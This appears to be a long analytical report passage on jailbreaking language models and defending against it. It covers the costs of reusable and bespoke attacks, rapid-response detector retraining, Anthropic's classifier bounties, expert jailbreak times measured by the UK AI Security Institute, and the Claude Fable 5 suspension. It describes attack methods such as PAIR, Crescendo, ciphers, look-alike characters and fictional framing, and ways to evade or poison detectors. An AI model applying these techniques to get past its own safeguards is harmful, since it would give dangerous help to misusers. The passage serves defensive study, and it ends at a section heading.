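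Values for all three quantities on the same model are hard to find. FAR.AI's search costs are estimates of F for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues' times suggest that b was at least 15 minutes of expert work on their four models. An automated attack can make b much lower. Chu and colleagues' PAIR runs, which were unattended, took about 700 minutes for 160 questions, or a little over four minutes each. Reusing a prompt like DAN takes almost no effort, but in Anthropic's public challenge even the eighth question took at least three hours.

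Follow-up questions may also make a bespoke attack cheaper per answer. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) jailbroke 15 older models and then asked more questions in the same conversation. After a successful PAIR attack, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 56% of follow-up questions on the same subject (18% for Claude 3 Sonnet) and 20% of unrelated harmful questions. Some of the weaker models would probably have answered many of these without a jailbreak, so the averages overstate what the first success contributed. Even so, if follow-up questions cut the average cost of a bespoke answer from $8 to $5, the break-even point in the example would rise from 100 requests to 200.

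People who copy a jailbreak from a forum pay nothing to find it, so F is zero and reuse is cheaper from the first request as long as c is below b. Someone who has to find the jailbreak alone needs many questions to justify the cost. At the invented prices, 50 answers for the untrained weapon-builder in Anthropic's threat model would cost $400 with bespoke attacks and $700 with a reusable jailbreak. The reusable jailbreak would be cheaper only if F were below $300.

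## Retraining detectors on newly seen jailbreaks

A reusable jailbreak is worth finding only if it works long enough to justify the effort. A developer can shorten that time by retraining a detector on each new attack, which is quicker and cheaper than retraining the main model. When a jailbreak is reported, OpenAI reproduces it, mitigates it and tests again. Anthropic updated its classifiers in June 2026 after a bypass of Claude Fable 5. Attackers can easily reword a blocked text, so the value of such a patch depends on whether it also stops variants of the attack.

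### A thousand copies of one attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a new kind of attack after seeing only a few examples of it. They doubted that any fixed defence would keep working, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best within hours of release.

They had a detector, Llama Guard 2, check each prompt before it reached GPT-4o or either of two small open-weight models. They then used six attack strategies, including PAIR, many-shot prompting, ciphers and Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject.

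Their best method starts with one successful attack. A language model summarizes the strategy behind it and writes about 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests, a step the researchers call proliferation. At the bookshop, one proofreading prompt would become a thousand, each about a different novel. The developer fine-tunes the detector on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, then adjusts its threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as before.

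With one example of each strategy, this reduced the success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and 93.6% for unseen variants. An attack that had worked on 500 of 1,000 requests would then work on two, and a variant with the same starting rate would work on 32. Using up to 25 examples per strategy generally lowered the success rate further, but most of the reduction came from the first example.

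When the researchers repeated the one observed prompt instead of generating variants of it, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test. With the variants, the rate was about 1.3%, even though some of the generated cipher prompts decoded to a muddled version of the request.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write search patterns that match suspicious wording. After one example, these patterns cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on variants than the retrained detector did. The detector had evidently learned something closer to the technique, whereas the patterns mostly matched particular strings.

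But the variants were not entirely new to the detector. It trained on all six strategies together, and one of the others already used the translated words, random characters and misspellings that the PAIR variant added. The cipher variant was a harder test because it used Morse code, which was not in the training examples. The researchers also chose every variant in advance, so the 93.6% doesn't show how well the detector would do against someone who adapts their attacks to what it blocks.

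### Reconstructing ten months of attacks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. They used data from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Traffic from a chatbot company would have been ideal, but companies can't release it for privacy reasons. The Internet Archive had 188 usable copies of the site's vote counts from 26 February to 27 December 2023, covering 76 suitable jailbreaks.

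For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random, imitating two kinds of user. A novice picks a prompt in proportion to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). An experienced user follows trends and picks in proportion to the votes a prompt is gaining that day. Each draw had an even chance of imitating either user, so:

chance of picking a jailbreak = ½ × its share of all net votes + ½ × its share of the votes gained that day

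Suppose three prompts have 60, 30 and 10 net votes, and that day they gain 0, 2 and 8. Their chances of selection are 30%, 25% and 45%, so the third prompt, a newcomer, is already the most likely choice although it has the fewest votes.

This gave 3,000 jailbreaks, and the researchers combined each with a different harmful request. They added about 900 more from Shen and colleagues' collection after checking the labels. Only about a third of the distinct prompts they took from that collection were universal jailbreaks, and many of the others were long stories meant to produce sexual content. The 19,650 harmless prompts are real messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

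The attack stream is therefore largely synthetic. Votes measure a prompt's popularity on one website, and there is no evidence that anyone sent these prompts on these days. The researchers also treat a jailbreak as new on the day its votes peaked, which may be long after someone first posted it. Each of the 76 texts appears about 40 times on average, with different requests, so later copies are easy to recognize. The data leaves out bespoke attacks, conversations and optimized suffixes.

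### Error rates with and without retraining

The researchers trained a small Llama model to detect jailbreaks on one month of labelled data, then tested it on data from the following nine months. They set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at the start to 5.5% in the last month. Weekly retraining prevented almost all of this increase.

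| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month's training only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| First month's training only, tested on last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels, tested on last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Surprisingly, the detector did as well when retrained on its own labels as on correct ones. Each week it classified the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it as if all its labels were right. This works if attacks change slowly. Suppose the bookshop's detector can already detect the proofreading prompt, and customers switch to a similar one about copy-editing. The detector labels most of the new prompts correctly and is retrained on them, which prepares it for the next small change. If customers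 switched to a completely different prompt, the detector would label it harmless and be retrained on that wrong label.

Self-labelling also needs enough labelled data at the start. A self-trained detector that started with one week of labelled data instead of a month missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about was also no better than not retraining.

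### Finding attacks the detector misses

Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, to detect attacks unlike any in the training data. It checks only conversations where the model has already responded harmfully. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the system puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different type of harm. If a test model's responses cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the text as a jailbreak.

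The system counts types of harm because a long story written for one request often produces the same kind of answer even when a different request is inserted. In effect, active monitoring tests whether a jailbreak is universal, so it misses bespoke attacks by design.

At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on unfamiliar ones. Among attacks that had produced harmful responses, it found 79% of those with GCG suffixes and 51% of those with suffixes from AutoDAN, another automated method. The retrained detector, after months of training on handwritten jailbreaks, found only 14% and 10% of these optimized attacks.

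Updates to a commercial detector also covered new versions of a targeted technique much better than they covered other techniques. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of updates to a detector sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. It measures performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. On requests disguised as mathematical symbols, the score rose only from 58 to 69 out of 100 during five rounds aimed at other threats, then rose to 97 when the sixth round targeted this technique. The sixth round also raised the score from 77 to 92 on a published attack of the same type that was not in the training data.

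### How long a patch takes

Neither academic experiment measures how long a developer needs to discover an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize harmful responses after the model has sent them. They consider rapid response best suited to misuse that takes many answers over a long period, because it can't undo the harm from a single dangerous answer.

Ming and colleagues report that once a threat is discovered, Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming it and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training prompts in eight hours, and retraining takes another six. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the detector needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did most of the work. Between April and June 2026, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack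 in low-resource languages, which the models that write the training data handle poorly.

These are Sangfor's own figures, and the 16 hours are counted only from when someone notices the attack. Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums, so an attack may work for weeks before then. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it can also train a new classifier on synthetic jailbreaks that resemble the ones it discovers. Its 2025 estimate of 1 to 10 days for adjusting a classifier is longer than Sangfor's figure, but the two may not cover the same steps.

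Other systems try to speed up discovery. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automatically searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers and adds them to its records, which helps only with published attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts that differ from its training data and learns from them. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trains an automated attacker and the model against each other, so that the model learns from attacks that outsiders have not yet used on it.

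### Attackers who change the attack after a patch

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. This assumption matters especially for self-labelling, because an attacker who found a wording that the detector classifies as harmless could send it thousands of times, and the next update would train the detector to let it through. Sangfor keeps a human check at the start of each update partly to prevent this kind of poisoning.

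The more recent *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tests the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash against two attack programs that revise their prompts after each failure. The table gives their success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, fixed | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor, fixed | 93.4% | 35.2% |
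| Self-Evolving Defense | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 reduced the success of plain harmful requests from 26% to 3% but had almost no effect on AutoDAN-Turbo. The last defence in the table changes during the attack without retraining. After each conversation, a judge model checks for harm. If it finds any, another model writes a general rule about what to check and how to respond. For later requests, the system adds the most relevant rules to the defended model's instructions.

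This defence starts with no rules and derives each one from a successful attack, so some early attacks will inevitably succeed. Its advantage was smaller on stronger models. On Kimi K3, it reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 19.4% to 10.4%, while SafeHarbor reduced it to 12.2%.

Defenses look more effective in tests where the attack method doesn't change. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that its rules cut attack success to near zero after one batch of 20 attacks, but the later batches used the same attack method as the first.

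*CAITLYN* (2026) comes closest to measuring how long a new rule keeps working once attackers respond to it, although it studies prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. An attacker who could read the new rules had five tries to rewrite each of 113 blocked inputs. Fifty contained a fixed string that the attack needed and the rules matched, so rewriting couldn't help. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the rules. A patch is much harder to avoid when it targets something the attack needs, and most jailbreaks written in ordinary language have no such string.

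### Harmless requests

Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can flag more harmless messages than attacks. If one message in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a million messages contain 100 jailbreaks, and the detector also flags about 1,000 harmless messages. Only about one flagged message in 11 would be an attack. In Piet and colleagues' data, about one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so false alarms make up a tiny share of the prompts the detector labels as attacks. Their experiment doesn't test what happens when a detector retrains on its own labels in ordinary traffic, where most of the messages it labels as jailbreaks could be harmless.

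Peng and colleagues found that their best method only minimally increased refusals of harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts used in training and testing all came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the detector may have partly adapted to that collection. It might wrongly flag other users' harmless requests more often.

The harmless examples used in training can determine whether a patch blocks only a jailbreak technique or a whole style of writing. OpenAI's November 2023 patch blocked even simple arithmetic inside a DAN prompt. Sangfor's original detector was similarly overbroad, catching 97% of harmful role-play prompts in a test but also flagging 67% of the harmless ones. After Ming and colleagues retrained it on harmful and harmless requests in the same role-play style, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. That second rate is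 still far too high for a detector that checks every message. By comparison, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) refused 0.05% of real traffic, though most of that traffic probably looked nothing like a jailbreak.

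## Universal jailbreaks against models guarded by classifiers

Developers can shorten the time a jailbreak works by patching it quickly, and they can also make working jailbreaks hard to find. Anthropic and OpenAI aim most of this effort at universal jailbreaks rather than at attacks that unlock a single answer.

### Why one answer is less dangerous than many

Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak assumes that an untrained person would need many detailed answers to build a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by an Anthropic team led by Perez and Sharma, explains that these answers must also be reliably correct, because that person can't check them.

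OpenAI makes a similar argument in its GPT-5.6 system card. Someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with laboratory problems, so frequent refusals and account bans would slow them down. A cyberattack takes the model dozens to hundreds of steps. If every step needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the model performs worse and the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially.

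Whether costs really grow that fast depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who can simply retry a failed step pays about ten times as much for ten steps as for one. If a single failure ends the whole attempt, for example because the developer bans the account, then:

chance of completing N steps = s^N

Here s is the chance of getting through one step. If s is 60%, the attacker completes ten steps only 0.6% of the time.

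Perez and Sharma's team used the same 60% in a simple calculation about a long scientific process, because the best participant in their first bounty got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. They assumed the attacker gets partial information on the other steps, and concluded that classifiers could reduce the language model's help by several orders of magnitude. They call the calculation illustrative because it treats all steps as independent and equally hard. A real attacker might find the missing answers in a textbook, or might never get past one essential step.

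### Training classifiers from written rules

The team's classifiers begin with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The chemistry list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The bookshop from earlier sections could write a constitution that lets its assistant discuss a novel's style but not name the murderer.

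A language model without refusal training then writes many requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless responses. The team translates and paraphrases this text or adds known jailbreak techniques to it. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team adds a large amount of harmless text and trains the classifiers on the mixture. The list of allowed subjects is essential to limit false alarms. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

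The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the user's input. The other reads the response as the model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

One high estimate is enough to stop a response, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. The team built this into the training:

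training score = (1 − w) × latest estimate + w × highest estimate so far

The weight w starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the third token's training score is 0.3, its own estimate, when w is 0 and 0.8, the highest of the three, when w is 1. Starting with the latest estimate keeps training stable because the classifier learns from every token, not just the highest-scoring one.

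To compare the layers of defense, the team reran a sample of prompts from its bounty. The prompts succeeded 14% of the time on a model with only refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training therefore helped little against these attacks, and the input classifier helped most.

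### The bounty and the public demonstration

For the bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. They had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak. For most of the program, participants could revise a submission once after Anthropic told them which answers had passed.

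Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports, nine succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When the team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. In the best reports, the attackers mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers, and the team thinks many of the answers they got were much less useful than the scores suggest. A software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response made one report seem to succeed on all ten questions.

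The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrated this estimate with participants' self-reported hours, so the true figure may be lower.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for a real product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased computing by 23.7%. In an automated test with synthetic attacks on chemical weapons questions, it cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the attacks were prepared in advance, and the bounty participants had never tried to break this version.

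Perez and Sharma's team then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

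Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It considered another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the jailbreak substantially for some of the other questions. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

The difference between one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 could be due to chance. If people found universal jailbreaks at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would still produce none about 28% of the time. The prototype's 44% refusal rate is a better reason than these counts to think that it was harder to break.

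The demonstration was also easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same target. The five days before the first success therefore show how long hundreds of people took to find a way through, but not how quickly Anthropic could have closed it.

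### Cheaper classifiers with fewer refusals

Further testing of the two-classifier design showed that some harmful responses appeared harmless when classified without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Perez and Sharma's team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by about 50%.

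The team then reduced the compute required by using two stages. The first stage uses little compute to check every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already produced internally. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has done most of the work. In training, the team averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't make a harmless response look dangerous. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the system combines two scores:

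final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination is more accurate than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier notice different things.

The team ran bounties on four versions of the system, with eight questions for each version. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

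| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight | Computing cost of the safeguards | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

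Participants reported that the four jailbreaks that fully broke the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find. The one that broke the exchange classifier took 100 hours. On the final system, participants spent about 1,736 hours and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours and was not universal.

The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but the numbers are too small to show that it is the most robust. If its true rate equaled that of the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. At the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards over the course of the bounties.

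A system with a zero in the table may still have a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The savings are better established. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version, and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop seems to have come before the final design, since the oldest system in the table already refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

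Some attacks on the older classifiers also made the protected model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. Because the loss varied so much, attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Hours of expert work at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, whereas a bounty pools the efforts of many people with very different skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On questions about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second.

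This roughly 40-fold increase comes from comparing two different tasks. The experts broke the first system in ten minutes by looking up and applying a publicly known attack, but they had to invent a new attack for the second. The first system might also have taken hours to break if its developer had already patched the known attack. The change is still an improvement for defenders, because a novice can copy a public attack much more easily than invent a new one.

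In 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps.

AISI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds before its release that July, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after each set of findings. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

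The testers had far more access than a real attacker would. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. They could therefore see which layer had blocked a response and why, and change the right part of the attack. An outsider would probably need longer, because they see only that the system blocked a response. This may also help explain why FAR.AI, using fixed combinations of mostly public techniques, found no universal jailbreak for the same model.

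These figures don't form a clear trend, partly because they cover different kinds of misuse. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on AISI's jailbreak tests, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The six hours for GPT-5.5 may therefore be a strong result for cyber safeguards, even though it is slightly less than the seven hours for biology on an older model.

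OpenAI's measurements also suggest that cyber misuse is harder to detect than biology misuse. On difficult test examples, its monitoring system for the GPT-5.6 models caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The two sets may not be equally difficult, so the comparison is approximate.

Resistance to jailbreaks also varies widely between developers. Davies said that some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. In a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found almost no connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes improvements in resistance mainly to the time and money that developers spend on safeguards, so a newer model is harder to break only if its developer has invested in protecting it.

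The testers also improve over time. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. If safeguards and attackers improve at the same pace, the number of hours stays the same even though an attacker with last year's methods would now fail.

Luck also affects these figures, because each comes from very few searches. Suppose a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs seven hours on average. It will succeed within two hours about a quarter of the time. Davies himself called attack time a "pretty rough metric".

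### OpenAI's automated search and retest

OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning and the kind of optimization that produces adversarial suffixes.

OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best jailbreak it found. Each task can take hundreds of interactions with software tools, so the jailbreak had to keep getting past the safeguards until the task was finished. This is a more demanding test than counting harmful answers to separate questions.

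| Test on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards before the fix | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards after the fix | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill. The safeguards stopped most attacks even before the fix, but an attacker who could complete one task in ten would still have had a useful tool. OpenAI calls the jailbreak universal because it can work on many different requests without being redesigned for each one, but it did not meet FAR.AI's 75% standard for universality against the full system.

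The 0% applies only to that attack. OpenAI doesn't report a success rate for reworded versions or for a new search against the repaired system. The result therefore shows that the fix stopped a known jailbreak, but not how much of the underlying technique it covered. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported before the release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

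Four private companies also tested the system, starting on 3 June 2026. They largely agreed with AISI about the safeguards, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before it released the model. The safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. Some of what they block is legitimate, so OpenAI lets users resend a blocked request to a less capable model.

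OpenAI concentrated on the surrounding classifiers for GPT-5.6, then put more work into the model's own resistance for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026. OpenAI reports, based on internal and external testing, that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. The testing included new automated searches and a check that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work. That check helps prevent old attacks from returning, but it doesn't measure how long a new one would take to find. The claim is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI gives no figure comparable to AISI's hours.

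### Time to find and time to fix

The hours in these tests measure how long people took to find a jailbreak. How long it keeps working after that depends on how long the developer takes to notice the attack, change the safeguards and confirm that the change works.

There is much less evidence on how long jailbreaks take to fix. The four companies testing GPT-5.6 began on 3 June, and OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. If the model came out that day, OpenAI took at most about five weeks to fix any one of the jailbreaks they found. The fixes could have been much faster, since the companies found jailbreaks throughout that period. They also reported them directly to OpenAI, so these cases don't show how long OpenAI would take to notice a jailbreak that someone kept secret.

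OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI reported its jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The six hours is the time it took to find the jailbreak, and it is unclear whether the final update stopped it from working.

Both times affect how often attackers have a working universal jailbreak. If they start looking for a new one whenever the developer fixes the last:

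share of time with a working jailbreak = time to fix / (time to find + time to fix)

Suppose a team works seven hours a day and finds a jailbreak in one day, and the developer needs four days to fix it. The team then has a working jailbreak 80% of the time. If the search takes 100 hours, or about 14 days, the share falls to 22%. If the search still takes one day but the developer fixes the jailbreak in one day instead of four, the share is 50%, so a fast response alone can't compensate for safeguards that experts can break in a day.

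Anthropic estimated in 2025 that public universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. Under the same formula, that would require each search to take at least four to nine times as long as the fix. The formula underestimates availability when attackers plan ahead, because someone who finds a second jailbreak before the developer fixes the first can switch to it without a gap.

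## Claude Fable 5: a narrow bypass and a 19-day suspension

A developer can stop a jailbreak it cannot yet patch by taking the model offline. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because it saw no other way to comply with a US government order. The jailbreak that prompted the order seems to have been narrow, but most of the public evidence about it comes from Anthropic.

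### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

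At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. It left its other models running.

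The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak and had read a report it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow, potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts. The government had to decide within days of the release whether one bypass might lead to worse ones, and it had no agreed scale for judging the bypass.

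On 26 June, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026) says in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that these organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

### What the bypass unlocked

In its June statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. A demonstration had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. According to the account of 30 June, Fable 5 also wrote code in one case showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

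Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write it.

If these results are right, the outputs in the report gave an attacker nothing that other models didn't already offer. The results don't show what else the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber skills unique to its strongest model, but it does not report trying the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models miss. It also does not say how many attempts the weaker models had or how much guidance they got on where to look.

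The exploit is harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards classes exploit development as high-risk work that the classifiers should block, because attackers can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. It places finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find in a low-risk category, much of which Anthropic would prefer to allow. The bypass as a whole was therefore minor only if the exploit added little to what other models could do.

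### What CAISI confirmed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". Poireault also attributes this verdict to Anthropic, so the public knows of it only through the company.

Even taken at face value, the verdict is about the safeguards in general. Anthropic does not say that CAISI repeated the comparison with weaker models, measured how often the patch works, or agreed that the bypass was harmless. The government's decision to lift the controls suggests that it was satisfied, but doesn't show which of these points persuaded it.

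Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak has better outside support. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published four weeks after the model's return, reports none for Fable 5 within the scope of its tests. But FAR.AI was looking for broad attacks and would have discarded a technique that worked only on simple vulnerabilities.

### Pliny's claim

Pliny, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who had used a synthetic-data prompt against GPT-5.2, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents to develop the prompts and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the methods included look-alike text characters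 and fictional stories. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, and that the classifiers work independently of those refusals. Some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also searched recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

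The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Someone who talks a model out of a refusal has bypassed one safeguard, even if the classifiers would have blocked a more dangerous answer. Anthropic counts only attacks that bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with serious harm. The system prompt doesn't resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security problem.

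The answers Pliny got from another model may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests to Fable 5 that the classifiers block. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened. It keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, so it can check, but outsiders have only the screenshots and the company's reply.

### The safety margin

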